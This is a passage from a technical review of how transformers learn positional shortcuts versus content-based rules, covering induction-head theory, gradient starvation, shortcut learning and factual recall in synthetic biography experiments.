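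The effect of diversity also depends on what is varied. Adding triggers does not teach this model a more general matching rule. Each trigger needs its own entry in the key-query matrix, so more triggers just divide the induction signal further. Even a model that passes the test for every layout has learned to match only the triggers it was trained on. The induction heads that Olsson and colleagues described are much more general, since they work on repeated sequences of random tokens.

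### Why longer contexts help, and what they cost

The ranges 3 to 8 and 20 to 25 both contain six equally likely lengths, but the second has a lower ratio. In the first range, the shortest sequences have much more influence than the longest, because 1/3 is almost three times 1/8. In the second, 1/20 is only a quarter larger than 1/25, so the six lengths have nearly equal influence and no single positional link stands out.

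Longer sequences can only even out the influence of the filler lengths already in the training data. With six lengths, R cannot fall below 1/6, and with a single length it is always 1. So if the threshold is 1/N_trg, the training data need at least as many different filler lengths as triggers.

Widening a range of lengths that starts at 1 lowers R very slowly. If lengths from 1 to K are equally likely, R is 1 ÷ (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K), which shrinks only as 1/log K. With ten triggers and a threshold of exactly 1/10, the range would have to run from 1 to 12,367. If it starts at 10 instead, it only has to run to 26, which is 17 lengths.

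However, the computation for attention grows with the square of the sequence length ℓ, so Kawata and colleagues looked for the distribution of lengths that minimises the average of ℓ² while keeping R at or below 1/N_trg. The best distribution uses only lengths from 1 to N_trg, with probabilities proportional to ℓ. Longer sequences are then more frequent by exactly the amount needed to offset their weaker influence on the gradient.

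With four triggers, the probabilities of lengths 1, 2, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. Dividing each by its length gives 0.1 every time, so R = 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, exactly the permitted 1/4. The average of ℓ² is 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 4 + 0.3 × 9 + 0.4 × 16 = 10. Here is how that compares with some alternatives:

| Lengths | Probabilities | R | Average ℓ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | Equal | 0.48 (too high) | 7.5 |
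| 1 to 4 | Proportional to ℓ | 0.25 | 10 |
| 4 to 7 | Proportional to ℓ | 0.25 | 34 |
| 4 to 10 | Equal | 0.23 | 53 |
| 1 to 31 | Equal | 0.25 | 336 |

This solves a simplified problem that treats the unknown constant as 1, so it would be a mistake to use it as a recipe. It also conflicts with the theorem it is meant to satisfy, because the proof assumes that ℓ is at least 4. The example with ℓ = 3 breaks the same assumption. If ℓ is at least 4, the best choice for four triggers is the one in the third row, which makes the quantity being minimised more than three times as large.

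The calculation also counts only the computation per sequence, and both variety and length may increase the number of sequences needed. A second theorem shows the same transition for a finite training set, provided it is large enough. For equally likely lengths, the number of examples that guarantees the result grows in proportion to the number of lengths. For the value matrix, it also grows with roughly the square of a typical length, so the range 20 to 25 needs about 20 times as many examples as the range 3 to 8. These numbers are upper limits on what training requires, and the real requirement may be far lower. With 16 tokens and two triggers, one factor in the formula for the value matrix is 262,144, yet 8,192 examples were enough to produce the predicted pattern in the plots.

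Training may also take longer. The time before an induction head appears grows quadratically with sequence length, which Muşat and colleagues attribute to a weak early signal. The second layer has to learn to match the label's preceding item, but at first the untrained first layer passes on only a weak signal of that item, mixed with everything else in the sequence. This signal gets weaker as the sequence gets longer. The researchers gave the positions random codes, which ruled out any positional shortcut, so the delay comes from learning the content-based rule itself. If the same relation held in a model like Kawata's, doubling every length would require about four times as many training steps, each with four times the attention computation.

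### A shortcut that is never wrong in training

The two stretches of filler in each training sequence are always equally long, so the halfway rule is 100% correct on the training data whether R is 1 or 0.1.

So variety works here by *dilution*, not by showing the model that the shortcut is wrong. The data spread the positional cue over many forms, each of which still gives the right answer, so training doesn't strengthen any single form enough for it to dominate. A *counterexample* is a different kind of variety, a training example on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer, such as a sequence with two filler tokens before "fox lamp" and four after it. A model that always copied the halfway token would have a high loss on that sequence, and further training would push it away from the rule.

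To judge whether a dataset is safe from a shortcut, we need to know whether it contains counterexamples or only dilutes the cue. If it contains counterexamples, a model that relies on the shortcut will do measurably worse on them, so ordinary accuracy is informative. If it only dilutes the cue, accuracy on new in-distribution sequences can be perfect under either rule. Which rule the model learns then depends on the relative sizes of quantities that nobody measures in normal training, including how often each layout occurs and how many triggers there are.

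If someone collects more data and most of it happens to have three filler tokens, R goes up and the same training procedure can now produce the shortcut, even though every new example is correct and consistent with the content-based rule. Kawata and colleagues do not analyse mixtures that include unequal gaps, so their theorem does not establish how many counterexamples would prevent this.

### Experiments with the small model

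Kawata and colleagues tested the predictions by training the one-layer model on 8,192 sequences for each range of filler lengths between 3 and 15, with every length in a range equally likely. The formula gives ratios from 0.57, for the range 3 to 4, down to about 0.16. They then tested each model on 1,024 sequences with unequal gaps. The total length always matched one from training, the harder kind of test described above.

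Accuracy tended to rise as the maximum length increased and the minimum stayed the same. With more triggers, the models needed a wider range of lengths to reach good accuracy. Both trends agree with the theory.

The wrong answers are more informative, because the theory predicts which ones the model should give. A model that follows the positional links should output the token at the halfway point, even though the pair has moved. The mixed entry "from fox, attend to position 5" should cause a second error. This entry doesn't depend on where the sequence ends and is strongest for the shortest training length, so a model that follows it should output the token at position ℓ_min + 2 in every sequence, where ℓ_min is the minimum filler length. This error should occur mainly with few triggers, because the mixed entry, unlike the purely positional link, is divided among the triggers.

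Both errors occurred, but less often as the maximum length increased. Errors at the halfway point were most common when the range of lengths was narrow. The counts include some cases where the predicted wrong token happened to be the right answer, so they somewhat overstate how often the models used the shortcuts.

These trends don't confirm every part of the formula. Raising the maximum while keeping the minimum fixed both adds lengths and lowers the ratio, so the number of different lengths alone would predict a trend in the same direction. A sharper test would compare ranges with the same number of lengths, such as 3 to 8 and 20 to 25, to see whether the second does better by the predicted amount.

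### A more realistic transformer

To test whether the result depended on using only two gradient steps and an embedding that already contains the previous token, Kawata and colleagues also trained a three-layer transformer with separate key and query matrices and a small feed-forward network in each layer. They trained all the parameters together using AdamW, a standard version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each parameter. The embedding contained only the position and the token, so the model had to learn to find the previous token.

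The experiment used a vocabulary of 32 tokens, only one trigger and 32,768 training sequences. The minimum filler length ranged from 4 to 20 and the maximum from 4 to 40. Again, more varied lengths led to higher accuracy on sequences with unequal gaps and fewer positional errors of both kinds. The change from one rule to the other was more gradual than in the one-layer model.

This is the best evidence that the effect isn't an artefact of the simplified model. It supports the direction of the effect but not the exact threshold, and it doesn't test the role of the triggers, since there was only one. Having a single trigger also makes the content-based rule easier than real induction, because the model only has to find whatever follows one particular token and never has to check whether two tokens match.

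The researchers stopped each training run once accuracy on new in-distribution sequences exceeded 90%. Both rules can reach that level, so this was a sensible point to compare them, but longer training might have changed which rule the models learned.

### What the theory leaves out

The most important restriction is that this model uses absolute positions. Dilution works here because "from 9 to 5" and "from 11 to 6" are separate links, and strengthening one does not strengthen the other. If a model could represent "halfway" as a single operation, sequences of every length would strengthen it, so varying the length would not dilute it.

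With rotary encoding, which *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* (2026) describes as the default in many language models, a head that works with relative distances would naturally learn a rule such as "go back four places". In the copying task, the answer is ℓ + 1 places before the second trigger, so this rule is perfect if ℓ is always 3. If ℓ ranges from 3 to 8, the rule is wrong in five sequences out of six, apart from chance matches. Varied data therefore contain counterexamples to the shortcut in this model, whereas they only dilute it in the other model.

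Varied distances could therefore work better in rotary models than the max-sum ratio implies, at least against this shortcut. Kawata and colleagues leave open which other positional shortcuts relative encodings allow. Existing theory is little help here because, according to *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, earlier theoretical work on induction heads left out the effect of rotary encoding.

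The single layer probably makes the content-based rule look easier to learn than it is. A positional link needs only one attention layer in any transformer, whereas the induction rule can work with one here only because the embedding already includes the previous token. In the two-layer model of Muşat and colleagues, the previous-item step in the first layer was the last part of the mechanism to develop. A positional rule that is available from the start could gain a considerable lead before then. The three-layer experiment suggests that varied lengths still help under these conditions, which the theorem doesn't cover.

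Finally, the theory describes only the beginning of training. It compares the strengths of the two rules after one step on each matrix, by which point the second step has already made the stronger rule dominant. In ordinary training, both rules keep changing over thousands of smaller steps, and the shortcut may reduce the loss so far that little gradient remains to strengthen the content-based rule. Finding out whether this happens, and how the number of training examples affects the outcome, requires experiments that follow models for longer.

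## Whether an early shortcut blocks the content-based rule

The positional rule's early lead would matter little if the content-based rule always caught up later. The usual worry is that a shortcut "crowds out" the better rule, but this phrase combines three separate claims:

- With little data, the positional rule fits the training examples better.
- Training strengthens the positional rule before the content-based one.
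- Once the model has the positional rule, hardly any signal remains to teach it the content-based one.

These claims imply different remedies. If the only problem is too little data, more examples of the same kind will fix it. If the model merely learns the positional rule first, longer training will fix it. If learning the positional rule removes the signal for learning the content-based rule, neither remedy may be enough, and the kind of data or the training method has to change.

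### Which rule fits better with little data

Cui, Behrens and colleagues (2024), in *A Phase Transition between Positional and Semantic Learning in a Solvable Model*, analysed an attention layer simple enough to solve mathematically. Its sentences have two tokens, each a random vector of d numbers, and the correct output for each token is a weighted mix of both. The correct weights are:

(1 − ω) × content weights + ω × positional weights

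The content weights depend on how the two tokens compare along a hidden direction. In the main experiments, the positional weights are always 0.6 for the token itself and 0.4 for the other one. The *mixing parameter* ω sets how the two sets of weights are combined, from 0 (only content matters) to 1 (only position matters). For example, if the content weights are 0.9 and 0.1 and ω is 0.3, the correct weights are 0.81 and 0.19.

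The model has to learn this from n examples by adjusting a single vector of d numbers, which it uses to compute both queries and keys. Cui and colleagues found two *minima*, settings of the vector where any small change raises the training loss. At the positional minimum, the vector aligns with the model's position vectors and is unrelated to the hidden direction. At the semantic minimum ("semantic" is their word for content-based), it aligns with the hidden direction and not with the position vectors.

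Which minimum has the lower loss depends on the ratio α = n/d, where n is the number of training sentences and d is the dimension of the hidden direction. For a wide range of ω, the positional minimum has the lower loss until α reaches a critical value, α_c, above which the semantic minimum does. This critical value generally rises with ω, because the content part of the task is harder to detect when position matters more. The positional minimum probably needs less data because the position vectors are built into the model, whereas the model has to learn all d components of the hidden direction.

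In one set of experiments below α_c, the attention layer did worse on new sentences than a much simpler model that learns one fixed set of mixing weights. So the positional minimum was not the best positional rule. In every setting the researchers tried, the attention layer overtook the simpler model only at or above α_c.

The first claim therefore holds in this model, although the result concerns the amount of data, not its variety. The task also differs from the "fox" task, where either rule alone fits the training data perfectly. Here, the target combines both rules unless ω is 0 or 1.

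A more serious limit is that the analysis shows which parameter settings have a low loss (the *loss landscape*), not which ones training reaches. Cui and colleagues reached the two minima by starting gradient descent close to each. For the semantic minimum, they started from the hidden direction itself, which nobody would know in practice. When they used random starts with Adam, a close relative of AdamW, the model could reach either minimum at d = 100. At larger d, it reached the semantic minimum less often than the positional one, and many runs reached neither.

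Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks*, analysed training from random starts in a very similar model. They drew a new example for every training step, so the model never ran short of data, but it could still end up at the wrong minimum. In one version of the task, theory predicts that training reaches the semantic minimum when ω is below about 0.64. Just above that value, the semantic minimum still has the lower loss, but the steepest way down from a random start leads to the positional one. In 64 simulations for each value of ω, the share that ended at the semantic minimum changed close to the predicted point.

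In that range, the early shortcut blocks the better rule, and more data of the same kind would not help. Training can fail to find a good solution even when one exists, and this also seems to happen at every level of diversity in experiments on fact recall. Part of the reason here is that the model's one adjustable vector has a fixed length, so it cannot line up fully with both the position vectors and the hidden direction. A model with several heads has more room to line up with both.

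### Which rule comes first

In *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026) observed how the three attention heads of a one-layer transformer divided a task. In their sequences, the next token depends on the previous 12 tokens, which form three groups of four. The nearest group has the most influence and the farthest has the least.

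At the start, each head spread its attention evenly. By step 60, during what the researchers call the competitive phase, all three attended mainly to the nearest group. By step 300, one head had moved to the second group, and by step 1,000 each head had a group of its own. The model's predictions changed in parallel, first resembling those of a model that could see only four tokens back, then eight, then twelve.

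The heads begin with the most informative positions, which are not necessarily the nearest. The same stages appeared when the researchers reversed the order of importance. When all three groups mattered equally, the model learned a random one first, then the other two together.

The experiment shows that a model can learn one pattern first and still learn the others, but it can't show that position is learned before content, because every pattern in this task is positional. The nearest group only partly predicts the next token, so the remaining loss keeps training heads to use the other groups. In the "fox" task, the halfway rule fully predicts the answer, so no such loss remains.

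With smaller training sets, the models went through fewer stages of this process. With 600 training samples, the model gave very little weight to the third group, even after it had started to fit random noise.

Positional heads don't always form first. In the number task of Urrutia and colleagues, the symbolic heads that carry the answer through the layers formed early enough to support positional heads that appeared later. However, those symbolic heads only have to preserve what is already at the last position, which is easier than what the induction head has to do in the copying task. In the copying task, the early gradient also favours position when filler lengths are too similar.

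### How a learned rule removes the signal

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki et al., 2020) gave a mathematical account of the third claim. Training raises the right answer's score in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that answer. Once one rule has brought p close to 1, training barely strengthens any other rule that would give the same answer.

Suppose a model has to choose between two tokens, and the positional rule already gives the right one a lead in score. The content-based rule has contributed nothing yet. This is how much push it receives:

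| Lead from the positional rule | Probability of the right token | Push on the content-based rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.0067 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 |

At a lead of 5, the push is about 75 times weaker than at the start. It never reaches zero, so this mechanism can make the content-based rule much slower to learn, but not impossible.

Pezeshki and colleagues demonstrated the effect by training a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points that formed interlocking curves on a plane. In one arrangement, the network needed both the horizontal and vertical coordinates, and it learned a curved boundary. The researchers then shifted the points slightly so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used only the horizontal coordinate, which left the boundary very close to some of the points. Neither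 longer training nor several standard techniques against overfitting changed this.

They also proved that when two features of unequal strength overlap in the training examples, strengthening the stronger one reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one. The proof assumes two classes and a network so wide that its output is nearly a linear function of its parameters, so it does not cover a transformer whose attention patterns form during training.

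They proposed penalizing large output scores. This stops the dominant feature from driving the loss almost to zero, so some training signal remains for the other feature. With the penalty, the network in the example with the points learned a curved boundary with more room on each side.

Hidajat, Stoll and An (2026), in *Grokking as Structural Inference*, found a similar effect in attention. They studied *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and then, after thousands of further steps, suddenly starts to get new examples right. In their one-layer transformer, the small network that follows the attention head memorises the examples first. They proved that the gradient on each attention score is then at most

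constant × √loss

where the constant depends on the current weights. If the loss falls from 1 to 0.0001 and the constant stays the same, this limit becomes 100 times smaller. The head practically stops learning where to attend, even though it has not yet found the informative tokens.

The wait ends because of *weight decay*, a common training setting that shrinks all the weights a little at every step. This gradually weakens the memorised solution until the model makes errors again, which restores the gradient that the head needs. According to the theory, halving the weight decay doubles the wait. Adding a term to the loss that directly rewards attention to the right tokens removes the wait, but this requires knowing which tokens those are.

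Weight decay was one of the techniques that failed in the example with the points. One likely reason is that memorising many separate examples takes large weights, while a simple rule such as "go by the horizontal coordinate" does not. A positional shortcut is also a simple rule, so if it fits all the training data, there is no obvious reason for weight decay to remove it unless the content-based rule needs even smaller weights.

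A direct test is to make the simple rule useless and see whether the better one develops sooner. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* (2024) reports such a test on sequences in which each token depends on the one before it. The models first learned to predict tokens by how often they had already appeared in the sequence, which delayed the correct rule. Models trained on sequences where these frequencies didn't help learned the correct rule faster, even when tested on the original kind of sequence. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023) reports apparent evidence of the same problem in language models trained to fill in hidden words.

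The delay can end without any change to the data. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, gave transformers one example of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, and the start of a second example of the same pattern. After "cup fox fox, bird salt" the answer is "salt", and after "cup fox cup, bird salt" it is "bird". To test whether a model represented the pattern itself, they replaced the average internal vector for one pattern with the average for the other and counted how often the answer switched.

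Li and Webb first made this measurement when each model reached 95% accuracy. The answer switched in 0% of trials for models with a vocabulary of 50 tokens and in 5% for those with 100, but in nearly all trials for those with 500 or more. When they continued training the small-vocabulary models far beyond that point, the rate rose sharply. The models had apparently started with a rule based on token statistics and replaced it later, a change that ordinary accuracy would not have revealed.

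### Predictive features and available features

Starvation explains how a leading rule stays ahead. To explain why a particular rule leads in the first place, *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) separates two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the right answer in the training data, and *availability* is how easily the model can extract the feature from the input. Hermann and colleagues point out that "strength", as Pezeshki and colleagues define it, combines the two.

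In their experiments, each input combined an intended feature with a shortcut, and they could set the predictivity and availability of each separately. The intended feature indicated the right class 90% of the time. The networks preferred the shortcut when it was equally predictive but more available, and even when it was less predictive if it was much more available. In one test, the shortcut was right 85% of the time and had 64 times the intended feature's amplitude in the input, and deeper networks relied on it more. Image experiments gave a similar result, where networks could favour a larger coloured shape over a smaller but more reliable one.

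In the "fox" data, the halfway rule and the induction rule are both right every time, so they can differ only in availability. Dilution makes the halfway rule less available but no less predictive, while counterexamples make it less predictive. The results of Hermann and colleagues suggest that a few counterexamples may not be enough to stop a model from relying on the shortcut if it is far more available.

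A shortcut's availability and its correlation with the right answer are hard to measure separately in a trained network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that measured availability rises with this correlation. A feature can therefore appear more available because it matches the right answer more often in the training data.

### When a lopsided dataset helps

*When Data Imbalance Helps* (Chou and Hoang, 2026) describes a case where a stronger shortcut in the training data helps models learn the better rule, so shortcuts do not simply crowd out better rules. The models read five whole numbers from 0 to 19 and classify their sum as odd or even. The positional shortcut is to check only whether the first number is odd or even.

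For 3, 8, 1, 6, 5, the sum is 23. The sum and the first number are both odd, so the shortcut works. For 4, 8, 1, 6, 2, the sum is 21, which is odd, but the first number is even, so the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The *shortcut ratio* r is the share of training examples on which the shortcut works. At r = 0.5, the first number carries no information about the answer, and at r = 0.9, the shortcut is right nine times out of ten.

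The researchers trained 30 models of each kind for 15,000 passes through 16,384 examples. A model counted as generalising if it ever got all 2,048 test examples right, and every test example was a counterexample to the shortcut. These are the shares that succeeded:

| Model | r = 0.5 | r = 0.7 | r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, one head | 3% | 23% | 7% |
| One layer, two heads | 3% | 33% | 3% |
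| Two layers, one head | 0% | 53% | 67% |
| Two layers, two heads | 0% | 67% | 77% |

The two-layer models did best with the strongest shortcut. Those with two heads learned the shortcut before the content-based rule. At r = 0.9, their attention to the first number peaked at 0.67 on average and had fallen to 0.31 by the time they generalised. So a model can drop an early positional rule even when that rule is right on 90% of the training data. One-layer models rarely stopped using it at that ratio, perhaps because the same few parameters had to implement both rules.

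Chou and Hoang explain the result as starvation in reverse. If a model knows only the shortcut and r is 0.9, it gets the lowest loss by giving the shortcut's answer a probability of 0.9. The error is then 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 on an example where the shortcut works, and 0.9 on a counterexample, where the right answer has a probability of only 0.1. Each counterexample therefore pushes on the model 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9 times as hard as an example where the shortcut works. In general the ratio is r ÷ (1 − r), which is 1 at r = 0.5 and about 2.3 at r = 0.7.

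The researchers measured these gradients in a related task, where the shortcut is to check whether the largest number is odd or even. At r = 0.9, one-layer models had average ratios of 8.8 and 10.6, close to the predicted 9. Two-layer models averaged 16.8 and 26.7. As the examples that fit the shortcut stopped contributing, the counterexamples increasingly determined what the model learned.

This can't be the whole explanation, because the 9:1 ratio applies to single examples. Out of 100 examples, the 90 that fit the shortcut contribute a total error of 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the 10 counterexamples contribute 10 × 0.9 = 9. All of them push towards the correct rule, with an average error of 0.18. At r = 0.5, a model that has learned nothing has an average error of 0.5. The stronger shortcut thus changes where the signal for the correct rule comes from and reduces its total.

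A simpler explanation is that the shortcut is a useful first step in this task. With r = 0.5, knowing which of four of the five numbers are odd does not help predict whether the sum is odd or even, so a partly learned rule does not reduce the loss. With r = 0.9, learning which numbers are odd reduces the loss immediately, and the full rule requires the same knowledge.

Two of Chou and Hoang's other results fit this explanation. In a version with remainders after division by three, where the first number matches the answer a third of the time by chance, two-layer, two-head models succeeded in 93% of runs at r = 0.15, 0% at r = 0.33 and 90% at r = 0.5. Success depended on whether the first number was informative, in either direction. When the largest-number task used only numbers from 0 to 10, all ten of these models generalised even at r = 0.5, so balanced data were not harmful in themselves.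 Finding the halfway position in the "fox" task does not help a model match tokens, so it is not a stepping stone of this kind.

Models often escaped the shortcut only temporarily. With weight decay raised from 0.1 to 0.4, 21 of the 30 two-layer, two-head models reached a perfect score on the largest-number task at r = 0.9. But 15 of those 21 later fell back to nearly relying on the shortcut, and only 6 kept the correct rule. The success rates in the table count any model that ever reached a perfect score, so they may overstate how many ended training with the correct rule.

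A second layer does not always help either. When the task was to find the sum's remainder after division by three and the shortcut used the largest number, the best one-layer models succeeded in 50% of runs, and the best two-layer models in only 27%. Hermann and colleagues had already found that depth made a shortcut bias worse.

Escaping the shortcut this way requires counterexamples. At r = 0.9, about 1,640 of the 16,384 training examples contradict the shortcut, whereas no example in the "fox" data contradicts the halfway rule. Once that rule has driven the loss close to zero, no group of examples with large errors remains to push the model away from the rule.

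A model can still rely on a shortcut when its training data contains some counterexamples. In the sentence-pair data that McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen examined, the ratio for the word-overlap rule was 0.89. BERT still relied on overlap, even though it has many more layers than these small models. But BERT is normally trained on such a task for only a few passes through the data, and some of Chou and Hoang's models needed more than 10,000 passes before they began to move away from the shortcut.

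### Two ways to sort

Random starting parameters can also decide which rule a model learns. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer to sort 16 different whole numbers. The experiment is a clear example of two rules that fit the same training data, but it doesn't test position against content because the models had no positional encoding.

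All the models learned to sort almost perfectly at the training length. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted every list, so they had been using only the first layer. Others got practically every list wrong, so they had been using both. On longer lists, the models that used both layers remained almost perfect and the others failed.

Small changes in the scale of the starting weights strongly affected whether models used both layers. When both layers started at a scale of 0.01, 26 of 100 models used both. When the second layer started at 0.013, all of them did. When the first layer started at 0.012, none did. The researchers suggest that the layer with the larger starting weights develops first. If the first layer solves the task early, the second may never receive enough gradient to become useful, much as in gradient starvation.

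A shortage of data can't explain the difference, since training used 60,000 batches of 4,096 random lists. But the lists weren't varied enough to expose the one-layer solution's weakness, which is that it fails on runs of consecutive numbers, such as 41 to 56 in shuffled order. A random choice of 16 numbers from 1 to 128 can produce such a run, but far too rarely to influence training. As lists get longer, the numbers in them have to be closer together, and a list of all 128 is a single run.

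Task difficulty also affected how many attention layers the models used. Nearly all used one layer with numbers up to 64, while most used both with numbers up to 512. Wider embeddings made models more likely to use only one, presumably because a single layer could then tell close numbers apart more easily.

However, the simpler solution isn't always the shortcut. When the researchers trained the same kind of model to find the smallest number in a list, the models that used one attention layer did better on longer lists. Those that used both layers had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which is also rare in short lists and common in long ones.

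## Fixed wording and the recall of facts

In the experiments so far, the model could work out the answer from its input, but to answer a question such as "Where was Abraham Lincoln born?" it has to recall the fact from its parameters. Here too, if every copy of a biography gives the same facts in the same order, a model can learn to predict the person's employer either from the person's name or from the sentences before it. Only the first rule works when a user gives only the name and asks for the employer.

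### One biography per person

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people to see which rule a model learns. They drew each person's name, birth date, birth city, university, major and employer at random, and set the work city to the location of the employer's headquarters. Each biography had six sentences, one for each attribute besides the name, and gave the full name only in the first. For each sentence they picked one of about 50 wordings, such as "was born on" or "came into this world on" for the birth date.

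In *pretraining*, a transformer with 124 million parameters learned to predict the biographies of all 100,000 people. In *fine-tuning*, a shorter second stage, it learned to answer six questions about each person in one half of the population. The test used the same six questions for the other half. The model had seen these people's biographies in pretraining but no questions about them.

With one biography per person, the model memorised the text almost perfectly. It predicted the first token of each attribute correctly more than 99% of the time, but it answered only 9.7% of the test questions. It did best on the birth date, the attribute that always came right after the name. Its 33% score there accounts for more than half of the average. A model with 682 million parameters that saw each biography 1,350 times also failed. Fine-tuning could produce nearly perfect answers about the people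 whose questions were in the fine-tuning data, so the question format did not cause the low score.

Allen-Zhu and Li then changed only the pretraining text:

| Biographies per person | Wording | Sentence order | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One version | Same for everyone | 9.7% |
| 1 | One version | Random, fixed for each person | 4.4% |
| 5 | Five versions | Same for everyone | 41% |
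| 5 | One version | Five random orders | 70% |
| 5 | Five versions | Random | 96.6% |

Because the number of training steps stayed the same, the model trained on each person's details about 540 times whether they came in one version or five, so extra exposure can't explain the gains.

In the dataset with the worst result, each person's biography never changes, although the corpus as a whole is varied. Each wording occurs in about 2,000 biographies, and each of the 720 possible sentence orders occurs in about 140. Here, variety per fact, not just across the corpus, let the model answer questions about those facts. Shuffling each biography once even did slight harm, perhaps because the birth date had always come right after the name, and no attribute did so consistently after the shuffle.

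### Where the model stored the facts

Allen-Zhu and Li examined the pretrained models with *probes*, simple classifiers used to predict an attribute from a model's internal vectors while leaving the model almost unchanged. They fed in a biography and placed a probe just before each of the six attributes. Each probe had to predict all six, including those still to come. If a probe near the start can predict the employer before the biography mentions it, the model has linked the employer to the name.

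When each person had one biography, with the facts in a fixed order, probes predicted the employer with only about 2% accuracy, close to guessing, until just before the employer appeared. Accuracy then jumped to 99.5%. By that point the model had read the birth date, birth city, university and major. Allen-Zhu and Li call this a "flawed logic", in which the model infers a person's employer from their birthday and university.

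The flawed rule is a shortcut that relies on a template cue, the fixed order of statements. It fits the training text because the earlier facts identify a person about as well as the name does. There are 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 birth cities, which makes more than 13 million combinations for 100,000 people. A question such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" includes none of those facts, so the model can't apply the rule.

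When the training data included five reworded and reordered versions of the text about each person, the probes predicted all six attributes with nearly 100% accuracy before the first one appeared. The results of a second kind of probe, which received only the person's name, closely tracked accuracy on the questions. If pretraining had not linked an attribute to the name, none of the fine-tuning settings tested compensated for this.

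The probes also help explain the poor result with one random order per person. The birth city comes first in one sixth of shuffled biographies, so a probe at the first point should reach about 19% accuracy even if the name carries no information about a birth city that comes later. The measured accuracy was 19.2%. For most people, then, the name alone still carried almost no information about the birth city.

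Replacing pronouns with the person's full name, like changing the sentence order, can weaken the flawed rule. With five wordings in a fixed order, the first probe identified the employer 5.5% of the time. When the researchers also replaced every "she", "he" or "they" with the full name, that rose to 98.1%. The name was then in the same sentence as the employer, which presumably made the direct link between them easier to learn.

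Another dataset grouped the attributes into three pairs, such as university then major, and shuffled the order of the pairs but not the order within them. The probes predicted the major much better once the university had appeared, so the model still depended on the fixed order within pairs. The work city had a similar problem because it follows from the employer. A model can predict the city from the employer without linking it to the person's name, and the city was the weakest attribute in the question tests.

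Shuffling biographies resembles varying the filler lengths in the copying task, which dilutes the positional rule. In shuffled biographies, the university comes before the employer only about half the time, while the name always comes before the employer. More training examples therefore strengthen the link from name to employer than the link to the employer from any other single attribute. No biography contradicts the flawed rule, so shuffling also works by dilution, although nobody has proved a corresponding theorem for stored facts.

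Adding questions to pretraining can also improve recall, without any change to the biographies. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this with questions about half the population, accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even with one biography per person. The model first learned facts from the questions, which put the name close to the answer, and only later connected them with the biographies. Adding the same questions after pretraining helped little.

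### How well-documented people help the others

Varying the wording of some facts can help a model recall others that appear in only one wording. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and reordered biographies, to a population with one shuffled biography each. They pretrained a model on both groups and fine-tuned it on questions about the celebrities only. Accuracy on questions about the rest of the population rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. With more natural biographies written by a language model, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

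When general text from Wikipedia and books replaced the celebrities' biographies, the model still had trouble recalling the biographical facts. The benefit of the celebrities' biographies was also smaller when the two groups' biographies differed in format, for example when only the celebrities' had shuffled sentences. Varied examples seem to teach the model a way of storing facts that carries over to other facts of the same form.

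Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) partly explain this result in a follow-up experiment, reported in *How do language models learn facts?* They trained a smaller, 44-million-parameter transformer on similar biographies. They generated a new biography each time a person came up, with the sentences in random order and the name in every sentence. For each person, they held back 5 of the 25 wordings per attribute and tested the model on those. When they removed parts of this variety, they found that random sentence order was crucial and that the model also needed some variety of wording.

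The model learned in three stages. It first learned which attributes were common overall. Its accuracy on individuals then plateaued near zero for a long time before it began to learn who had which attribute. During this plateau, it was developing attention patterns that carry information from the name to the place where the answer appears. To test whether these patterns were the bottleneck, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model with the attention patterns of a fully trained one, and the plateau disappeared.

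The same attention patterns work for every person, so a model can learn them from examples about some people and use them for all. That would explain why training on celebrities helps the model recall facts about everyone else. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that the benefit was especially large in the earlier experiment because the other people had only one biography each, whereas in their own data no one's biography was ever repeated.

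### Separating wording from position

Rewording a biography changes several things at once. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) built a smaller task that let them vary each one separately. Each fact is a pair of tokens, a source and a target. Whenever the source appears in the first half of a 50-token sequence, its target must appear in the second half. The other 48 tokens are background, drawn from a vocabulary of three tokens.

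The training data combines 100 facts with 10 templates. Each template specifies the positions of the source and target, along with a table of probabilities for which background token follows which, which plays the role of wording. The *diversity parameter*, DIV, is the share of templates in which each fact appears during training. At 0.1, a fact appears in one template, and at 0.9 it appears in nine. Changing DIV changes only which facts and templates occur together, and the frequency of each fact and each template stays roughly the same.

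At test time, a four-layer transformer receives the first half of a sequence and generates the second. In-distribution tests use combinations of fact and template from training. Out-of-distribution tests use the remaining combinations, in which the model has seen the fact and the template before, but not together. Factual recall counts as correct if the right target is the only fact token in the model's output, regardless of its position.

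In-distribution recall eventually became perfect in all three designs, at every level of DIV. The out-of-distribution results depended on what differed between templates:

| What differs between templates | Recall in new templates when DIV is 0.1 or 0.2 |
|---|---|
| Background statistics only | Slightly delayed |
| Positions only | Severe, lasting failure |
| Both | Severe, lasting failure |

In addition to the harm to fact recall, long training made the model's background predictions worse on new pairings when the background statistics differed between templates and DIV was below 0.3.

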